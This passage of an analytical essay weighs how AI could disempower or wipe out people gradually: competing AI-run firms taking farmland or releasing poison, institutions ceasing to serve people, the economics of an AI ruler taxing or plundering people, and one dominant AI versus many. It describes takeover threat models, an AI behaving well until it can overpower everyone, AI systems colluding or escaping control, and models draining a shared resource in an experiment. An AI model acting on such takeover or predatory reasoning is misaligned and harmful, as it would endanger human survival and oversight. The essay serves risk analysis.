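Even if he is right, a small minority would need a long time. Suppose such people own 5% of industry and cover farmland with panels, while everyone else leaves it alone.

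Growth they need to cover all the cropland: 44 ÷ 0.05 = 880-fold

That takes almost ten doublings instead of five and a half. If everyone else gave up 20% of their growth to protect people, the minority would still hold only about 17% of industry when it reached the last field. The majority would have years to stop the minority and far more money to do it.

Poison changes this because a small group could make enough of it. Otherwise, people who accept replacement matter mainly if they run something important, such as a leading AI company or a government, or if the majority is too divided to act. Critch's own remedies include rules that keep people involved in industry, as well as social events that help people enjoy being alive.

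### Governments that want to survive

Shulman's argument works even if many owners are careless. In 2021 he put the output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, together about 40% of the world total of over $130 trillion. He noted that AI and computing were even more concentrated. A handful of governments could therefore reach an agreement and force everyone else to comply, as long as their AI advisers told them honestly about the danger.

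Within each country, he expected officials' AI systems to spot and help suppress any AI company that tried to overthrow the government. He added that these safeguards could fail if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could prevent it.

In a production web, an army that gets its drones, fuel and food from AI-run firms can't easily fight them. Governments could keep some factories and power stations of their own to supply the army, but those would cost money and fall behind the firms' newer ones.

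A reader of Critch's 2024 essay argued that governments could help because people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The reader therefore expected it to be easier to win political support than to agree on whether extinction was coming and which policies would prevent it. AI could speed up both kinds of agreement, and in a slow scenario people would have advanced AI for years before the damage became fatal.

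That is a good reason for hope about pollutants nobody has identified yet. But climate change shows that agreeing on the cause isn't always enough to solve the problem.

### Why states and markets serve people

Shulman assumes that governments will keep representing people, or at least their leaders' wish to live. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed.

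Their example is a cup of coffee, which a customer can buy because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money. The customer, in turn, has money mainly from working. In the United States, about 60% of output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and firms lose their main reason to make coffee for them.

People also steer the economy on purpose, through boycotts, strikes and careful shopping. Kulveit and colleagues think this matters less than the economy's unplanned dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. States also depend on people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even brutal regimes eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet people's basic needs. A state funded by taxes from AI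 companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

The paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, firms bid up land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people can't afford necessities, and nobody maintains the supply chains that people depend on. Some things, such as entertainment, might stay cheap even then because they mostly require cognitive work, which would be cheap, rather than land. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards extinction, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely it is or how long it would take.

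Norway is a partial counterexample. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of a good AI future as a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil and benefits that reach everyone. Equatorial Guinea has also had large oil revenues, but one man has ruled it since 1979 and much of the population is poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so the comparison suggests that people should secure their political rights before the AI money arrives.

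Neither country tests the theory fully. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so their government still needs them.

Institutions could also lose the ability to help. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to challenge AI decisions falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. The usual remedies, such as registers that let people contest decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These dates are only as reliable as the model. One proposal that doesn't depend on them is to keep some important decisions with people even where AI would decide faster, because people who stop making decisions forget how to make them.

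### Whether ownership would last

If people can't rely on wages or votes, they might still live on what they own. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that they would gradually lose control of their capital too. He compares them to the landowning aristocracy, which held most of the wealth and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years.

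He gives five reasons. Factories replaced farmland as the most valuable kind of property, and owning a lot of farmland didn't guarantee owning factories. Investors couldn't buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new businesses, some of which needed little outside money. Landlords also couldn't judge how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they charged too little and the industrialists kept the difference. AI systems that could own money might build up savings in the same way.

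The fourth reason is that any such loss compounds as the economy grows, and the fifth is that shareholders have little control over managers. Human managers already know far more about a company than its investors do. AI managers would know even more and act much faster, so owners might lose control in practice long before they lost their shares.

The effect of compounding depends on the rate of loss. Suppose people lose a fixed percentage of their share to AI systems each time the economy doubles, and the owners of industry receive nearly all the income. The table shows their position when the economy is 44 times today's size.

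| Share lost per doubling | People's share of the economy | People's total income compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 42 times |
| 10% | 56% | 25 times |
| 50% | 2% | About the same |
| 70% | 0.1% | 6% |

Millidge uses 1% to illustrate the mechanism, but thinks that today's incumbents probably capture less than half of new value. At a 10% loss, people could outbid solar developers for every field with less than 2% of their income. At 50%, doing so could take about 40% of their income, and at 70% they couldn't afford it. People could therefore survive losing most of the economy, as long as their total income keeps up with the price of land.

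The aristocrats' fate supports this. They lost their dominance to other people, under laws that still protected their property, and some of their descendants are still very rich. Millidge doesn't claim that extinction would follow. He expects people to become richer for decades or even centuries, and to keep political power after they lose economic power. In his view, long-term survival depends on how fiercely AI systems compete and how much their demand for resources overlaps with people's.

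A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* objects that the aristocracy was never a single class with a single interest. The commenter also finds a peaceful handover to AI agents less troubling if people regard them as deserving heirs, as they do their children. This moral view is close to one of the attitudes Critch warns about, though it assumes that people survive the handover.

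A more serious objection is that the new rich of the Industrial Revolution were people, and nobody could own them. In an essay on machine intelligence and capital, Christiano argues that machines, land and ideas differ from workers because whoever produces them can probably own and control them. If so, a new AI-run business adds to some person's wealth. This holds only while the law stops AI systems from owning property and the systems obey their owners. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, legislatures grant robots the same rights as people, so wealth can legally pass out of human ownership. Millidge himself sees little economic incentive to build fully independent agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy, and he wants a ban on AI populations that can copy and support themselves.

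In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell also expects ownership to last, and worries that this could lead to extreme inequality. AI could help owners control their wealth for generations, without the shocks that used to break up large fortunes. Unless the rich became unusually generous, only a steep worldwide tax on capital would prevent that inequality. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that slow catastrophes become more likely, because powerful people have less reason to care about everyone else.

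Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, report that the Gini coefficient for public shares in the United States is already above 0.9. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. It would be 0.9 if a tenth of people split all the shares evenly, so that each held ten times an equal share. In the earlier pollution example, anyone with more than about five times an equal share profited from the damage. Under this distribution, every shareholder would therefore vote to keep polluting, and the other 90% of people would have no vote. Owners would vote differently if the pollution could kill them, but their self-interest again protects the last survivors better than it protects the majority.

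Growiec and colleagues conclude that in a fully automated economy nearly all income would go to physical capital such as computers and robots. They therefore favour giving everyone a stake in that capital, or taxing it to pay everyone an income. They assume that people have successfully aligned the AI. Of the measures in this section, a universal stake would do most to extend the owners' safeguard to everyone, provided people couldn't sell it when they were short of money.

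Ownership works best for farmland. A court can protect a field for whoever holds the deed, but nobody holds a deed to the air.

### Resistance along the way

In most gradual scenarios, including Critch's, people protest late and lose. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this implausible. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including feedback that worsens the danger but leaving out feedback that would limit it. In his view, people interpret new technology, organise against it and change its course.

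He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising, as Hollywood's writers showed when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Some people would also come to depend on the AI industry and defend it, so he expects open conflict between the two camps. By "social singularity" he means the point when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives.

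Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave this out, and his point about differences between countries is the most useful for judging the risk of extinction. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently. If one region protects its fields, people survive there even if farming ends elsewhere. But if a poison can spread through the whole atmosphere, one region's failure to act could kill people everywhere.

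Jedlička's historical cases are less reassuring. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites. Soldiers can refuse orders or change sides, but automated guards might not. Protest would therefore be most effective while firms still need workers and governments still need human soldiers. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of his branches are, and he says his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

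### What AI defenders could do about pollution

People could also build AI systems to protect themselves. Such systems could defend against an attack by repairing software, shooting down drones or threatening to strike back. Threats do little to prevent a by-product such as pollution unless the defenders can penalize the polluter. But pollution, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to defences, so a filter that stops a particular gas this year will also stop it next year.

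Protecting farmland would be close to ordinary defence, because a firm has to move machinery onto a field to use it. Defenders would only need to make seizing a hectare cost more than the panels could earn there. Stopping a gas from a foreign factory is much harder, because defenders would have to persuade or pay the factory's owners, or attack the plant, which could start a war.

They could also try to clean the air. At sea-level pressure, the whole atmosphere would fill about 4.3 billion cubic kilometres. Pushing each cubic metre through a filter might take 100 joules, roughly what some facilities that capture CO2 from the air need.

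One pass: 4.3 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres × 100 joules ≈ 120,000 TWh

Removing 90% of the poison, since clean air mixes back in: 2.3 × 120,000 ≈ 275,000 TWh

That is almost nine years of electricity at today's rate, not counting the filters. An industry 44 times larger could supply it in about ten weeks. But the defenders would need the use of that industry, and the factories would have to stop releasing the poison.

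Sheltering people takes far less. Filtering the air in a well-ventilated room uses roughly 22 kilowatt-hours a year per person, so doing it for everyone would take about 0.6% of the world's electricity. Growing food indoors takes much more. If people couldn't farm outdoors and about 1% of the electricity for indoor lamps ended up as food, each person would need about 12 kilowatts around the clock. Feeding eight billion people this way would take about 27 times today's electricity. Feeding 1,000 people would take 12 megawatts, which a few large wind turbines could supply.

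Defenders with modest resources could keep some people alive, which would be enough to prevent extinction. To save billions, they would need an industry almost as large as the one doing the damage. Even a small shelter would have to last as long as the poison did. It would need land that no AI-run firm took, and spare parts for its lamps, pumps and turbines, either made in its own workshops or bought from firms willing to sell them.

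## Many competing AI systems compared with one dominant AI

A shelter with its own air and crops keeps people alive only if whoever runs the industry outside leaves it alone. In the production web, hundreds of firms would each have to do so. In a unipolar world, one AI system would decide. Writers on AI risk disagree about which world is more dangerous.

### The same four questions

| Question | One dominant AI | Many competing AI-run firms |
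|---|---|---|
| What must go wrong? | One system has harmful goals and can overpower everyone else | All seven links in the chain hold |
| How much warning do people get? | Perhaps none, since the system does best to behave well until it can win | About 3.3 doublings of industry, if people notice the damage at 10% of the lethal level |
| Who could still stop it? | The developer before the takeover, nobody afterwards | Owners, courts and armies, though each grows weaker and none can do it alone |
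| Is sparing people affordable? | Yes, and no rival gains from it | Yes for all the firms together, but a firm that does it alone may lose ground |

A takeover requires only a few failures, but large ones, while extinction as a side effect can result from many ordinary failures. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a similar path. Bales assumes that many people and institutions share power, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. He argues that even then, harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could worsen one another and together become a catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to study.

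People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through disruption alone. This definition fits the production web, where people might no longer be able to feed themselves even though nobody had taken charge of the food supply.

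A dominant AI could leave all the world's cropland alone without falling behind a competitor, but it would have to care a fair amount about people to do so. In the earlier example, ten polluting firms gain 90 between them and people lose 500. One AI that owned all ten firms would stop polluting only if it gave people's losses more than 18% of the weight it gave its own. Ten separate firms with a binding agreement would stop if each gave those losses more than 1.8%, because each firm would weigh its own gain of 9 against the full loss of 500. Several AIs that care only slightly about people could therefore protect them in cases where a single AI that cares just as little would not, provided they can reach such an agreement.

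### Bandits who stay and bandits who move on

A ruler with no kindness may still have a selfish reason to keep people alive. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compared two kinds of bandit. Roving bandits take whatever they find and leave, so people stop producing more than they need and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit settles down, keeps other bandits out and takes part of each harvest as tax. He profits when his subjects produce more, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and provides peace and other public goods. Olson called this stake in their output an "encompassing interest". By this argument, one secure tyrant is better for people than many competing thieves.

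Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the idea to an AI far stronger than people that gives their welfare no weight. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Suppose they produce zinc worth 100 a year. If the AI takes all of it, it gets 100 in the first year but only 10 in each later year, because people lose the incentive to produce. If it taxes them instead, it gets 40 every year. Let δ be the value the AI puts today on receiving 1 next year.

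Taxing every year: 40 ÷ (1 − δ)

Taking everything: 100 + 10δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Taxing pays better when δ is at least (100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.67

With δ at 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything 190. With δ at 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything 110. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more predatory.

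Rivals can make even a patient AI behave like a roving bandit. If the AI has a δ of 0.9 but expects a 30% chance each year that a rival will seize the mines, the zinc it hopes to collect next year is worth only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of its value today. That is below 0.67, so the AI takes everything at once. This matches Olson's observation that an autocrat who expects a short reign will confiscate property instead of taxing it.

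But rival AI systems can also protect people who can move between them. In Thompson's model, an AI that takes too much loses its subjects to a neighbour that takes less, so it holds back. He calls this a "market for theft". He ranks four cases from best to worst for people. In the best, governments can still punish an AI. In the second, people can only flee to a rival, and in the third they live under a single patient ruler. In the worst, they face many AI systems with weak claims and a single chance to steal. Even then, people could refuse to produce more than they need until an AI paid them in advance.

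Whether competition is better for people than monopoly depends on whether they can move away from the harm. If a firm took their fields, moving might save them as long as another region still had fields. Moving would not save them from a poison that had spread through the whole atmosphere.

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that settled bandits are much better than roving ones. He objects that Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both presided over famines that killed millions of their subjects. An AI might calculate its interests more coldly than they did, but its goals could also have nothing to do with output. Neither dictator came close to wiping out his population, and both needed workers and soldiers.

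### If people produce nothing the AI wants

Olson's ruler protects people because they produce something worth taxing. An AI that runs a closed loop needs nothing from them. Thompson briefly considers this case in his conclusion. He writes that such an AI would have little reason to steal but might do people great harm as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to do so.

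However, people with a strong reason to pay still cannot do so if the AI wants nothing they have. Thompson also argues that a patient dominant AI would keep its pollution at a sustainable level, but this holds only if the pollution reduces something the AI collects, such as zinc from healthy miners. An AI that collects nothing from people is in the same position as the firms in Case B, which lose almost nothing by polluting.

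Thompson answers the worry that people would be useless to a superior AI. Even if the AI were better at every task, its computing power might be more valuable on other projects, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to people. This is comparative advantage, which shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that a person's earnings would cover the cost of staying alive. At the earlier prices, solar panels on one person's share of the world's cropland would bring in up to about $5,000 a year, before the cost of the panels. A ruler that could use all that electricity would keep the person only if it could collect more than that from their work.

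Secure owners have removed people for profit before. In the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords kept their estates productive by evicting tenant farmers, because sheep earned them more than rent. Many tenants emigrated to Canada or Australia, but people would not have that escape if machines took over the whole planet.

If a dominant AI has no tax base to protect, the outcome depends on what it values. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that a single dominant AI could redistribute the world's resources however it liked, so the outcome depends only on how its creators aligned it at the start. With many systems, it depends on whether enough of them care about people.

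### Ten chances instead of one

*The Polarity Problem* considers whether people would be safer under one superintelligence that had defeated all the others or among a large population of them. It assumes that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. For ten systems with independent chances, the answer depends on what people need from the systems.

One AI cares: 10%

At least one of ten cares: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

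All ten care: 0.1¹⁰ = one in ten billion

The next table shows the same calculation for systems that are more likely to care. It also shows the chance that at least six of the ten care, which matters if a majority could force the rest to behave.

| Chance that each system cares | At least one of ten | At least six of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% | One in ten billion |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
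| 90% | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 90% |

One AI system that protects people might be enough to keep some of them alive. A system with a tenth of the world's industry could defend some farmland and easily supply power to shelters. For a long-lasting poison, the chance that every system cares about people matters more, because a single polluter can reach everyone. If each system is independently 90% likely to care, a single dominant AI leaves people safe 90% of the time, but ten systems all care only 35% of the time. At 90%, ten systems are safer than one only if the majority can stop the rest or if one protector is enough.

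The last column overstates the danger from poison, because a system that doesn't care about people may never have a use for it. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of caring, and each one that doesn't care has a 10% chance of finding a deadly chemical profitable.

Chance that one system releases no poison: 1 − (0.9 × 0.1) = 91%

Chance that none of ten does: 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 39%

A single AI is still much safer in this respect, but the difference in risk is far smaller than the difference between 10% and one in ten billion.

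### How independent the systems would be

These calculations treat the ten systems as independent. But a few companies supply most of the leading AI models, so ten firms in different industries might all run copies of the same two or three models. If copies of the same model always turn out alike, the result depends on the number of suppliers, not the number of firms. The table keeps the 10% chance and varies the number of suppliers.

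| Independent suppliers behind the ten firms | At least one firm's AI cares | All ten firms' AI systems care |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | One in ten billion |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If one supplier provides the AI for every firm, an economy of many competing firms has the same odds of human extinction as a single dominant AI. Having fewer suppliers makes it less likely that anyone protects people, but also less likely that anyone poisons them. Governments would also have fewer companies to inspect. A supplier could correct a fault in thousands of firms at once, but a bad update would spread just as fast.

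Different suppliers may not be independent either. In the energy-sharing experiment described earlier, models from three competing companies drained the shared store in almost the same way. Companies train their models on similar data by similar methods, and customers reward similar behaviour. But copies of one model can differ, since their owners give them different instructions. The true odds probably lie between the rows for one supplier and for ten, and nobody has measured where.

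### Whether rivals would protect people from one another

*Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a world that relies on one impeccably designed AI with one where almost everyone has access to powerful AI. It argues that history favours the second, in which safety comes from checks and balances.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, makes the case in more detail by comparing the worst, best and intermediate outcomes in the two worlds. In the worst outcome, AI systems treat people as slaves and later ignore or eliminate them. Wu thinks complete extermination is much less likely with several systems than with one. One system might block another's attempt if it thought the other would gain more from human extinction than it would. The systems might also be too busy fighting one another to bother with people, who could use the time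 to recover.

In the best case, all the systems try to help people, but they can still misunderstand. A system told to make people happy might drug them. A dominant AI that made this mistake would be hard to correct, but if one of many competing systems made it, the others could stop it. In the intermediate case, where some systems are friendlier than others, people could join forces with the friendlier ones against the rest.

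Wu's point about mistakes is the strongest of these, because it applies even when developers have done fairly well at alignment. The argument about extermination concerns deliberate attacks, and Wu doesn't discuss pollution. A rival has a reason to stop an attack that would strengthen the attacker. But if a plant makes money by releasing a gas that harms only people, a rival has more reason to copy the plant than to stop it. Governments could change this by rewarding firms for reporting one another's pollution, as long as the firms had a use for the reward.

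Wu also unintentionally weakens the case for independence. Wu expects a stalemate between AI systems partly because competition would give them all similar abilities and habits, including a drive to keep themselves running. Such similar systems would be less likely to include one that protects people.

### How speed affects each danger

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed affects whether people end up with many competing AI systems or one dominant AI. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the power of both grows at the same steady rate.

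| Time for power to double | Leader's power compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A six-month lead means little in a slow takeoff but might be decisive in a fast one. Bostrom has argued that the leader in a fast takeoff could use its advantage to disable competing projects and make its control permanent. Wu replies that a lead has to be large and last long enough to use, and that blocking a rival usually takes less time than conquering it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. However, it could not have made its arsenal 64 times as powerful as a rival's in six months.

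A participant in the 2021 discussion of Critch's post thought a slow takeoff would reduce the danger from a single AI system more than the danger from many competing ones. People would have time to find and correct a flaw in one system, so that danger would become small. With many competing systems, people could see the problem and still fail to coordinate. If takeoff is slow enough, most of the remaining risk would therefore come from competition. The participant added that the slow-takeoff scenarios require people to keep failing for years, and could find no exact precedent for that, though the response to Covid-19 and the years before the Second World War came close.

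The production web thus requires growth slow enough that many firms keep competing, but fast enough, or with damage obscure enough, that lawmakers don't act in time. A doubling time of one or two years, roughly what Binder considers possible, would probably meet the first condition. It would give people about three to seven years between noticing the damage at 10% of the lethal level and losing the chance to stop it. Governments have sometimes acted in less time than that, but they have also delayed for much longer.

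### How one danger could turn into the other

A world of many AI systems might not last. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes a near-endless number of interacting systems from an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few compete in a semi-stable balance. An oligopoly could become a monopoly through war, a sudden technical lead or, as Dai expects, merging. Thompson notes that if AI systems colluded, people would face them as a single ruler. In the production web, a single ruler might emerge after the firms had stopped needing people. It would then have no tax base to protect, so Olson's argument would no longer apply.

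A single dominant AI could also give way to many competing ones. To expand, it would have to delegate work to other AI systems. Thompson cites a 2018 paper in which the economist Joshua Gans argued that a paperclip-making AI might limit itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the systems it created to gather resources. If it took the risk and lost control of them, they might compete with one another for those resources. People would then face the dangers of competition without ever having owned those systems or had courts or armies of their own.

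A government that feared an AI race could try to build one AI strong enough to end it. This could work if the AI was reliable, but it would replace many small chances of failure with one large one. A mistake that rivals might have corrected would affect everyone.

### Critch's estimates

In the 2021 discussion, Critch put the probability of extinction through cultures loosening control of their technology at at least 10%, and the probability of one system taking over the world at no more than about 3%. He said both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years, because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

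*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) estimates a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of an early system and a further 50% chance from industrial dehumanization, which leaves a 15% chance of survival. The 50% is measured against all possible futures, including those in which loss of control has already doomed people.

Chance of dying out later, if people survive the first danger: 50 ÷ 65 ≈ 77%

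In both years he thought competition more dangerous than losing control of a single system, but the ratio between the two risks fell from at least three to one to about 1.4 to one. That is a large change for three years, though both sets of figures are one person's judgement. They are also not strictly comparable, because the categories differ between the two years. For example, losing control of one early system does not require that system to rule the world.

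He also expects the two dangers at different times, placing most of the 35% before 2030 and most of the 50% in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. Unlike his plan to keep human-serving industries strong, his remedy for loss of control is for governments to allow many uses of AI but strictly prohibit "uncontrolled intelligence explosions" in which AI research runs without people.

Critch partly agreed with the commenter who expected technology this advanced to kill everyone in some faster way first. He said that if extinction were complete within a decade, loss of control would be the most likely cause, while his 50% covers a slower process. He also attributes each death to whatever went wrong first, so if one system escaped control and its factories then poisoned everyone, he would count that under the 35%.

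The strength of the objection depends on the yearly chance that someone or something kills everyone quickly. Suppose that chance is fixed and that solar panels take 13 years to cover the world's cropland.

| Yearly chance of a quick extinction | Chance of getting through 13 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 5% |

If the yearly chance is 1%, the objection hardly matters, but at 20% people would almost never live long enough to lose their last field. That chance would depend on whether defences kept pace with new weapons, and the AI systems that closed the industrial loop might be good at building both. The objection is weaker for a long-lasting poison, because a much smaller industry could release a lethal amount within a few years.
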